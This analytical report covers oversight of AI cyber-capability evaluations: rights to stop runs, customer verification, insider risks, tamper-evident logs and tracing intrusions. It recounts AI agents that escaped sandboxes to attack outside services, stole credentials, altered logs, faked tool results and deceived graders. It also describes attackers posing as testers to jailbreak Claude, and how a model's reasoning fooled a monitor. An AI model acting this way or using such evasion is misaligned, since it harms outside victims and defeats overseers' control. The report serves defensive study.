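| Duty security engineer | The whole evaluation, and any service it shares | Nothing |
| Evaluation partner or owner of a live target | All activity on their systems | Nothing |
| People who signed the authorisation | The whole evaluation | The evaluation, after reading the incident record |

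The duty engineer should not have to ask the evaluation team before stopping an action, and also needs protection from blame if a reasonable stop turns out to be unnecessary. Without that protection, the formal right to stop will be of little use. OpenAI has not yet published who will hold these rights.

When a partner runs the test, both companies need a way to end it. Anthropic tells partners that their monitor should alert a person and end the exercise, but does not say who should employ that person. The developer should be able to stop the agent without having to reach the partner. Since the developer normally hosts the model, it can stop replying to the agent's requests, which prevents the agent from making new decisions. Programs the agent has already started may keep running, so the partner must also be able to shut down the sandbox.

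The time lost to a mistaken stop depends on what it interrupts. Blocking a coding step forces a retry, while ending a security test may waste a day of computing, judging by the length of Anthropic's runs. Pausing a whole training programme can delay it by weeks.

For single runs, the earlier 1% example gives a rough break-even point. Stopping every flagged run would waste 1,410 harmless runs to prevent six harmful ones, which is worth doing if an average incident costs more than 235 wasted runs. An incident like the one at Hugging Face almost certainly costs more than that, though some of Anthropic's smaller ones might not if the developer counted only its own losses. Much of the harm falls on outsiders, so a developer's estimate of the cost tends to be too low. This is a good reason to settle the rule for stopping runs before a test begins, when nobody is waiting for a particular run to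 finish.

Automatic stops could also distort evaluation results. A monitor may be most likely to stop the runs in which the model is most persistent, and these could include runs in which the model would have succeeded. Counting all stopped runs as failures would make the model seem less capable than it is, and the developer might then release it with too few safeguards. The evaluation team should report stopped runs separately and repeat them in a more secure environment.

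Stopping late can disrupt far more work than stopping early. Pausing one evaluation on 27 June might have delayed work by a few days. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI rebuilt a compromised cluster and, on 25 July, halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack and of the models derived from it.

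## When customers or staff direct the attack

A consultant whom a bank has hired to test its security and a thief who wants its customer records may give an agent the same instruction to find a way into a server and report what is there. The developer can see the request but not whether the bank agreed to it, so it has to decide how far to believe the customer. In agentic misuse, someone outside the developer's approval process chooses the target, so nobody has filled in a sign-off or listed the permitted systems.

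Refusing everyone would deprive defenders of the same abilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners used one restricted model to find more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in important software. But a developer that accepts every claim of authorisation will sometimes help an intruder.

### An intrusion presented as a security test

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 (GTG, short for Generative Threat Group, is its label for people who misuse AI). According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was almost certainly sponsored by the Chinese state. It tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

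The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also built software that split each attack into small tasks, which looked harmless when the model received them one at a time. Checking single requests would therefore have found little. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because it went on for so long, and spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

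Anthropic attributes 80 to 90% of the tactical work to the model, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, such as when to move from reconnaissance to a break-in and which data to take. A careful penetration tester might also pause for approval at those points, so a developer can't treat such pauses as a sign that the target system's owner has consented.

Anthropic attributes 10 to 20% of the work to people, but this is hard to check because it has not published the calculation. In its two worked examples, people spent 2 to 10 minutes on a stage that took the model one to four hours, and 5 to 20 minutes on another that took it two to six hours. That is about 3 to 5% of the combined time, so the 10 to 20% presumably includes other work.

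The AI's part in an attack may not include building the software. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described this as the hardest part and said it needed a lot of human labour. People also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. Klein said the operation was "not fully automatic", although he estimated that without Claude it would have taken a team of about ten.

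Outside experts raised further doubts. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attack. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had intervened. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely watched American model. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun told a US senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Anthropic also had to correct an early claim of thousands of requests per second. The corrected figure was thousands in total, often several per second.

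These objections are good reasons not to rely on the exact percentage. They are weaker reasons to doubt that the attackers posed as testers, because people have used role-play to get round models' safeguards since the first days of ChatGPT, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*.

### What a customer can prove

A developer can stop some impostors by asking customers for proof of identity, a signed agreement with the target's owner, or proof of control over the target's web domain.

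| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Who opened the account | Someone else takes over the account, or the real owner is dishonest |
| Signed engagement | That somebody signed a document | It is forged or out of date, or the signatory had no authority over the target |
| Control over a domain | That the customer can change the domain's records or website | The customer has already broken in, or the domain runs on another company's server |

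Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which show how these checks could fail. One Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, sent victims to imitation verification sites that relayed their details to a real service. After the victims passed a genuine identity check, the criminal took over the verified session. Anthropic does not say whether the criminal obtained AI accounts this way, but a developer's identity check could have the same weakness.

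An attacker may also have a real name and security background, and so could give a developer truthful evidence of security work. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organisations, included two undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that it had also infiltrated and extorted.

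A signed engagement is closer to what the developer needs, because it should record the owner's consent. However, testers have good reasons to black out a client's name before sharing the document. The redacted document can show that a firm does this kind of work, but the developer can't ask the client whether it agreed. The intruder's own paperwork doesn't help either, because GTG-50020 kept a scope file for each target, much as an honest tester would.

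Online services often check that a customer controls a domain by asking them to add an entry to its DNS records, which direct traffic to the right servers, or to put a file on its website. An intruder may be able to do both, so the check is most useful against someone who has not yet broken in. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, changed DNS records after compromising at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist working alone, planted files on a victim's website.

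For the riskiest work, the developer could ask the target's owner directly to confirm the targets and dates, using contact details that the customer did not supply. This is the only one of these checks in which the developer hears from the person entitled to consent. Many testing firms would dislike it because it would take time and reveal their client's name to the developer. It would also be excessive for someone who only wants to analyse a piece of malware.

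### Attacks from someone else's account

Several attackers in Anthropic's September report avoided sign-up checks by using stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model. Their activity then appeared to come from the keys' owners, who also paid for it. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. GTG-50029, a single person, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. This attacker tracked 42 targets, mainly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14.

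GTG-50020 took this further by attacking the companies that test and resell AI. The criminal got into one AI vendor's evaluation sandbox, stole its keys, and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Anthropic says the keys in these cases came from customers' systems and the attackers did not compromise Anthropic's own systems. An evaluation partner's sandbox therefore needs protection from outsiders as well as from the agent inside it.

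Another group, GTG-50021, sold supposedly cheap access to Claude. Its customers actually received a different model, along with software that stole their Anthropic credentials.

A developer has to compare an account's current activity with the customer's usual activity to tell whether the account has been stolen. A shop's customer service software that starts scanning government networks deserves attention even if the shop passed every check. Speed matters too, because one ShinyHunters intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

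Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This is somewhat reassuring, although the company could report only what it detected. Attackers still did serious damage with the more widely available Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. In several of the worst cases a person directed every step, so a developer that looked only for highly autonomous behaviour would miss these cases.

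### Restricted-access programmes

Developers offer their strongest cyber abilities to selected customers through restricted-access programmes. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. It named Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the project in June to about 150 more organisations, each of which first had to meet certain requirements.

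Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a broader scheme with three levels, which the company introduced in October. Glasswing members move to the highest level. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification; description of the work |
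| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of security work; background checks and controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | As for Red Team Access, plus a detailed review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches | Organisations and individuals | Review of the applicant; individuals need verified identity and a physical security key |
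| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Applicants mostly have to prove who they are and that they do security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm needs at least two certified testers, among other things, and can submit a redacted statement of work from the past year. Companies and governments with their own testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is the right condition, but the published requirements don't include sending Anthropic each approval.

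A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a further approval from Anthropic. To get it, the firm must explain how its service works and name an officer who signs off. Clients may not give the model instructions, and may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. The approval covers the service as a whole, and the requirements list no check that each client has consented.

OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and makes users responsible for staying within scope. Blue users remain subject to the standard safeguards on OpenAI's most capable general models. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

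Both companies therefore check the customer and largely trust what the customer says about the target. This should exclude many casual attackers, but a dishonest professional could still pass. As a second safeguard, Anthropic forbids some activities at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. It can enforce those bans without knowing who owns the target.

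Anthropic requires members to let it retain data to look for misuse, and by default it requires human review of automated safety flags. But organisations with an existing exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can join without data retention for internal work. OpenAI does not automatically give Daybreak members such an exemption, but has a separate arrangement for exemptions. Neither company states on its programme page how long it keeps the data, how many applicants it has refused or how many members it has removed for misuse. Without those figures, outsiders can compare the entry requirements but can't tell how well either programme works.

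### What members' staff do with their access

Critics argue that admitting a trustworthy organisation does little to control the people inside it. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that a company admitted by a vendor is not necessarily ready to use cyber AI.

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location using details from an earlier leak. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment,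 The Next Web reports.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the companies admitted to Glasswing probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. His number is a guess, and the leak reportedly came through a contractor rather than a member. Still, an organisation's good reputation is weak evidence that each of its employees is trustworthy, and even weaker evidence about its suppliers' employees.

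Anthropic's October rules partly address this criticism. At the two higher levels, an organisation may add only members of the team named in its application. Every administrator counts towards the limit, and exceeding it suspends access for the whole organisation. API keys at the lowest level expire within seven days, and Anthropic will ban them at that level from 15 December 2026. A seven-day expiry would probably have stopped ShinyHunters affiliates from using a stolen key for three weeks, although thieves can still steal live sessions.

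The lowest level has weaker controls on staff, with no default limit on users, and on Anthropic's Team plan everyone in the organisation gets access. At every level, many of the security controls depend on the organisation's own statement that it has them. OpenAI switches Daybreak off by default and lets administrators restrict it to chosen employees, but says it may verify a large customer as an organisation without checking each person.

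A member organisation can close part of this gap itself. Before an employee starts a test, another person could check the owner's consent and enter the permitted targets into the software that runs the agent. The employee could then use the model, but would have to choose from the permitted targets.

### Employees who run models with weaker safeguards

Some of a developer's own staff legitimately run models without the usual safeguards, so they may not need to steal an account or get through a verification programme to have that access. Suppose an engineer at Tarn Labs saves time on an ordinary web task by copying the settings from a cyber evaluation, which leave the cyber classifiers off. The engineer intends no harm, but the new task has an internet connection, so the agent can now reach outside systems without the classifiers that would normally block an attack.

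Anthropic says it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new evaluation safeguards. It has also extended its monitoring to most other internal work by agents running on its most advanced models. That monitoring is offline, so it may catch an improper run only after the agent has acted. For its most autonomous internal agents, Anthropic also uses sandboxes or auto mode's classifier, which can intervene earlier.

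Anthropic describes the planned controls as protection against accidents. A deliberate attack by an employee is harder to stop than an accident, because the employee may know what the monitors check for and have a plausible reason for switching off a classifier. The employee might also copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run it elsewhere without the developer's controls. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, which limits how many employees could do this.

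Developers could also build an approval check into the software that starts an agent. The software would keep the classifiers on unless it received a valid, current approval, and would load the permitted targets from that approval. The Tarn engineer's web task would then run with full safeguards, because the evaluation's approval would not cover it. A dishonest employee would have to deceive or recruit a second signatory, or bypass the software.

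## What to record and how to make the record trustworthy

Software that checks an approval before starting an agent can open the record of the run at the same time. Most people who later rely on that record, such as staff at a company that was harmed, will not have seen the agent act. They need enough detail to work out what happened and a way to check that nobody has altered the record.

### What one entry should hold

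Suppose that in run 137 of the Tarn Labs test, the agent finds a password on a practice machine and tries it on a stranger's cloud storage. The network blocks the attempt. Tarn could record this step as follows.

| Item | Sample entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Form for the T-7 test, signed by Lind and Achterberg | Who approved the test, and what did they allow? |
| Run and time | Run 137, action 412, 11 November, 14:06:31 UTC | When did this happen, and what came before it? |
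| Model version | T-7, version of 2 November | Which model acted, and where else is it running? |
| Safeguards in force | Cyber classifiers off, escape monitor on | What should have stopped this step? |
| Prompt | Third version of the instructions, full text attached | What had Tarn told the agent? |
| Reasoning | "This password might open a backup that contains the flag" | What purpose did the agent give? |
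| Tool call and result | Login command with the storage address; "connection refused" | What did the agent try, and what reply did it get? |
| Network traffic | One outbound attempt, blocked at the gateway | Did anything leave the sandbox? |
| Credential used | Password from the third practice machine, listed by a reference number | Whose access did the agent use, and who must change a password? |
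| Alert | Unlisted address; monitor paused the run and paged the duty engineer at 14:06:32 | When could Tarn have known? |
| Human decision | At 14:11, duty engineer Joost Reinders ended run 137 but let the others continue, because the block had worked and no other run had tried the address | Who decided, what did they know, and why did they choose this? |

Tarn can store the authorisation and the prompt once and refer to them in each entry. It should not write the password into the log, because anyone who can read the log could then use it.

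The model version has to identify the exact *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. Anthropic's January 2026 incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. An entry that gave only the product name could lead investigators to test the released model, which may behave differently.

Staff can easily forget to record the reason for a decision. OpenAI does not say why its on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June. They may have thought the scanning was a normal part of the test, or that it could not leave the research network. The first mistake calls for better training and the second for a better network check. A one-sentence reason written at the time would have shown which was needed.

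Long runs can also leave gaps in the record. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness sometimes replaces the older part of a run with a summary, which is called *compaction*. The developer should keep both the original text and the summary, since the model works from the summary afterwards. The Claude Mythos 5 run behind the PyPI incident went through two compactions. Anthropic later stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might rose from almost none just before the second compaction to about 40% just after it. Investigating the reason for that change requires the summaries.

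All systems that contribute to the record should use the same clock. OpenAI's timeline gives every event in UTC. METR had to reconstruct the times of messages on the agents' board and warns of small errors. The agents posted stolen Hugging Face credentials there within 26 minutes, so even a small error could put events in the wrong order.

### Finding the runs that matter

Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had transcripts of its incidents but had not noticed what they contained. It monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them live, but says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

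Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic has not published its sampling rate, so suppose a developer reviews a random 5% of its runs. The chance that the sample includes a single harmful run, such as the one by Mythos 5, is 5%. If an incident covers *k* runs and the developer reviews a share *s* of all runs, the chance of including at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

That gives about 19% for the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, and about 30% for all seven harmful runs. The reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. Sampling makes sense when people do the reading, but a developer can have software make a first pass over everything.

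Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access.

That selection was incomplete. The scan relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and Anthropic says it missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found this set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The fourth incident occurred in a January run that used the same partner's evaluation environment as the other three, but a different challenge. With a complete list of runs in that environment, investigators would have found it in July.

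Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, the logs of subordinate agents and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no other case of similar or worse severity.

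This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic did not overlook another incident like these, but weaker evidence about incidents that look different, because the designers of the search already knew about the four cases it recovered, and a program started by an agent can contact an outside system without the address appearing in the transcript. The result also does not rule out milder cases. In a separate check of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found that models had used several sandbox misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

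A developer needs an inventory of its runs before it needs a sophisticated way to search them. For every run, the inventory should list the model version, the company that built the environment, the location of the transcript and the date when somebody last tested the network boundary. The software that starts an agent can create each entry automatically. The inventory should include even runs believed to have had no internet access, because Anthropic was mistaken about whether its runs had access.

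The developer can check the inventory against a separate count of the runs for which the model's servers answered requests. If one of those runs is missing from the inventory, its transcript is probably missing too. This check also works for runs by evaluation partners, who may store transcripts on their own systems.

OpenAI also had difficulty assembling a full set of transcripts. Investigators from METR visited the company three times, and they received a more comprehensive set, to address gaps they had reported, only on the last visit, in mid-August.

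### Making later changes visible

Someone who finds an embarrassing entry may want to change or delete it. A developer cannot make tampering impossible, since somebody has to administer the storage, but can make any tampering easy to detect.

The basic tool is a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second text with the same fingerprint.

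In a *hash chain*, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before. If *eₙ* is the text of entry number *n*, its fingerprint is

*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁* ‖ *eₙ*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two pieces are joined together. Suppose someone at Tarn edits action 412 to hide the attempt on the stranger's storage. The fingerprint of entry 412 no longer matches its text. If the person recalculates that fingerprint, entry 413 stops matching, because its fingerprint included the old one. The person would have to recalculate every fingerprint to the end of the log.

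A computer can do that in seconds, so the chain alone gives little protection against someone who controls the whole log. Tarn must regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside that person's control, such as an auditor, who does not need to see the log. If Tarn later produces a log whose fingerprint differs from the deposited one, somebody has changed an entry that the deposit covered or cut off the end of the log.

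Entries made since the last deposit can still be rewritten. At the attackers' average rate of activity on 11 July, hourly deposits would leave up to about 320 actions exposed, compared with about five if deposits were made every minute. Each deposit is only 32 bytes, so there is little reason to wait an hour.

Hash chains suit the steps of a single run, which happen in order. They are slow for checking one transcript among millions, because the checker has to recalculate every link between that transcript and a deposited fingerprint. A *Merkle tree* makes this check much faster.

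To build a tree from eight transcripts, A to H, a program first calculates the fingerprint of each. It joins these in pairs and calculates a fingerprint for each pair, which leaves four. It repeats the process to get two and then one, called the *root*. The developer deposits the root with the auditor. To prove that transcript C belongs to the tree, the developer supplies C and the fingerprints of D, of the pair A and B, and of the group E to H. The auditor calculates C's fingerprint, combines it with the others in order, and compares the result with the deposited root.

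In a Merkle tree, each doubling of the number of transcripts adds only one fingerprint to the proof that a given transcript is in the record. For one transcript among 481 million, which is between 2²⁸ (about 268 million) and 2²⁹ (about 537 million), the proof contains 29 fingerprints and takes up less than a kilobyte. The auditor can check that transcript without seeing any of the others, which helps when most of them are confidential. Public logs of website security certificates already use Merkle trees.

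A developer could use both methods, with a hash chain for each run and a nightly Merkle tree covering the final fingerprints of all runs. They would show that a record has not changed since the deposit, but they cannot prove that the software logged an event. If Anthropic had built a tree from the 141,006 runs in its first search, every check would have succeeded even though the January run was missing.

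Neither method can prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. A hash chain would have preserved the false tool results that OpenAI's agents put into some of their transcripts. To expose them, an investigator needs a record from a separate source, such as a gateway that logs the traffic an agent actually sent.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

METR found that OpenAI's agents also altered some existing action logs that they could reach. The agents realised that OpenAI did not produce the transcripts from these logs, and METR did not see them successfully edit the original record.

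METR's findings are partly consistent with OpenAI's statement that the tampering did not affect its graders' and monitors' logs. The agents got some false results into transcripts as the software wrote them, but both accounts suggest that the agents failed to change existing entries in the logs that mattered. The accounts still do not agree completely, since a false tool result could mislead a grader who reads the transcript.

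Agents stole credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which could have put even better-protected records at risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the theft. OpenAI does not report that agents used the credentials to interfere with the tool, but a log is weak evidence about an agent that could have gained the power to change it, even if the agent never did so.

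The program that writes the log should run outside the sandbox and send entries to a storage system that allows entries to be added but not changed or deleted. That system needs its own administrators and login service. Its credentials must not be kept in the same secret store as those for the research systems, because an agent that broke into a shared store would get both sets. The evaluation team should be able to read the log but not delete anything from it.

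Different parts of the record should also come from different places. The servers that run the model can record the prompt, the reasoning and the tool calls the model requests. A network gateway can record connections, and sensors on the machine can record which programs ran. An agent that takes control of the machine beneath its sandbox, as one did at OpenAI, might be able to falsify a sensor's reports, but it would need a second break-in to change the gateway's records. Investigators can then compare the sources and examine any points where they disagree.

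An alarm should also go off when a sensor stops reporting. Otherwise an agent could hide its activity by switching the sensor off, and the developer would have an intact but empty log.

### What written reasoning can prove

A transcript usually contains the model's explanation of each step, and investigators may be tempted to treat it as proof of the model's guilt or innocence. Anthropic relied heavily on such explanations in July 2026, when it called Claude's belief that it was in a simulation arguably reasonable. Mythos 5, for instance, had written that the internet must be fake because it did not recognise the genuine certificate authorities behind its secure connections, and because the computers gave the year as 2026.

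When Anthropic withdrew that account, it said it should not have made such strong statements about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. Two findings from its later investigation support that caution.

Mythos 5 gave different answers depending on who it thought would read them. When Anthropic described a follow-up question as a private note that operators would not see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model had admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced what it was doing only 7% of the time. Anthropic points out that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of what the model believed.

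This does not establish that Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning referred to a simulated environment, 44 showed an internal signal that the environment was real. The tool's translations can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence.

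Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it sometimes reveals what a model's actions alone would not. OpenAI found that its agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the grader. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and was not acceptable. That passage shows that the model had considered this possibility before it went ahead with the upload, whatever it concluded afterwards.

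The same reasoning can help or mislead a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event. Anthropic ran one of these monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, both with and without the reasoning.

| Run | With the reasoning | Without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, because the model had described the harm | Would probably have missed it |

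Mythos 5's claims about a simulation persuaded the monitor that its actions were permitted. In the other run, the harm was not obvious from the actions alone. A developer should therefore have a monitor review each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either review raises a flag. This costs more and will raise more false alarms, but using only one type of review would have missed one of these two incidents.

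A developer's training methods also affect how far investigators should trust a model's reasoning. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic tries to avoid training models this way but found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its training runs. The record should link each model version to its training history so that investigators can check whether the model was trained this way.

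After an incident, a developer should first state what the agent did, using tool calls and independent logs, and then report what the agent wrote about its reasons. The developer should make claims about what the agent believed only after running replays and other tests. Those tests require the model, so the developer must preserve the relevant checkpoint along with the transcript. OpenAI moved its research model's checkpoints into restricted storage after the intrusion, which stops ordinary use without destroying the evidence.

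### Cost, retention and privacy

Storing transcripts is cheap. Tarn's 200 runs may use up to 20 million tokens each, or 4 billion in total. At about four bytes per token, that is 16 GB of text, which would cost well under a dollar a month to store at typical cloud prices. Complete copies of network traffic can be much larger, so Tarn could keep the time, address and size of every connection and store the full contents only for connections that leave the sandbox.

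Reading transcripts closely costs far more than a broad search. METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free, on an investigation of about 1,300 very long transcripts and the agents' messages. That is roughly $300 per transcript, including experiments. At that rate, reviewing Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts would cost nearly $3 billion, so Anthropic's search must have examined each one much more lightly. Developers have to combine a cheap search of everything with a close reading of a few runs, and they can repeat the search with better tools only if they have kept the transcripts.

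The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long to keep records. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, but investigators found that agents had first written a file to the package server on 20 April. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the evidence of the first message board and of the agents' use of strangers' Hugging Face tokens in May. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, after a six-month limit would have deleted the transcript.

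The EU's AI Act also sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. "High-risk" refers to particular products and uses, such as recruitment or the operation of critical infrastructure. A general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because it can break into computers.

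Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which could include an approved test on a live target, but even then Articles 12 and 19 would apply only if the system were high-risk. Articles 12 and 19 therefore probably do not apply to the internal capability evaluations behind the 2026 incidents. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document their adversarial testing, but it sets no period for keeping transcripts.

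Developers will mostly have to decide for themselves how long to keep records. Two years would be a reasonable minimum for the full record of any run with reduced safeguards, since it leaves a wide margin beyond the longest delay seen so far. Developers should stop deleting records as soon as anyone suspects an incident. They may also need the evidence after they publish their findings. In September, Anthropic corrected the time its malicious package had been online from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems its research model had entered from several to one.

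Long retention creates a further risk for the people whose data an agent took. The transcript of the most aggressive Opus 4.7 run may contain users' email addresses and chat histories, so the developer's evidence may include stolen personal data. Keeping it for two years risks another leak, while deleting it immediately could prevent the victims from finding out what the agent saw.

The developer can reduce this conflict by storing personal data in a separate encrypted file and putting only the file's fingerprint in the log. When investigators and victims no longer need the data, the developer deletes the file. The log still shows that the agent took something, when and from where, and the hash chain remains intact because the fingerprint has not changed. The program should add a long random value to the data before calculating the fingerprint and delete that value along with the file. Otherwise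 someone could calculate the fingerprints of likely email addresses and look for a match.

Access to the file needs its own record, with each reader's name and reason for opening it. Most people investigating an incident need to know that an agent downloaded a customer's messages, but very few need to read them.

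## Tracing an action to a developer, a run and a person

After an intrusion, the victim has logs from its own systems, and the developer has transcripts of what its agents did. They may not know about each other's records. Connecting the logs to the transcripts takes four links.

| Link | What investigators must establish | Evidence they need | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Whose agent reached the victim | Addresses, machine names, accounts and stolen credentials that appear in both sides' records | Victim, developer and any service in between |
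| Model | Which checkpoint chose the actions | Records from the servers that ran the model | Developer |
| Run | Which attempt at which task produced each action | A credential or machine name unique to the run, and a transcript with matching times and commands | Developer or evaluation partner |
| Person | Who approved the operation and who started it | The sign-off and the launch record | Developer |

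A victim can help identify the developer but usually needs the developer's help to identify the run and the person. When someone misuses an agent, tracing the person leads to a customer's account, which will belong to the wrong customer if the attacker used a stolen API key.

### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming an attacker. It also reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not know which model had been used, and suggested either a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an unrestricted *open-weight* model, which people can download and run themselves. Both guesses were wrong, because the intrusion came from a developer's own test with the safeguards switched off.

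On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On either date, the two companies had been in contact for days before anyone realised that the attack had come from OpenAI.

OpenAI made the connection while investigating the alert on 19 July. Staff examined a file that an earlier ExploitGym run had stored on Organization 1's platform, which led them to the account the agents had been using for storage. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files there. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion.

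This was suggestive but not conclusive, since Hugging Face was also replacing other secrets as a precaution. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. A second thief might have obtained the same credentials, but is unlikely to have also used the same storage account and left traces of OpenAI's server.

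The match came a week after the intrusion ended, and partly by luck, because OpenAI was trying to get some leaked credentials cancelled rather than looking for a victim. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face had noticed the server's name, or whether an outsider could have recognised it as OpenAI's. If an outsider could have, asking OpenAI directly might have led to the match several days earlier.

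### Why the trail was hard to follow

The agents worked through other people's accounts. Besides the Hugging Face accounts, they used four accounts on four other services, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They used one as a relay and one to store data, and only read from the other two. The logs of such a service attribute the activity to the account's owner, who had only left a credential exposed.

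Relays hide the origin in a similar way. Much of the attack on Hugging Face came from an application that a Modal customer had left open. Investigators needed records from that application to trace the attack further back, because each operator in a chain of relays normally sees only the connections to its immediate neighbours. Without the logs it recovered from the application, Hugging Face would have known much less about what the agents were doing elsewhere.

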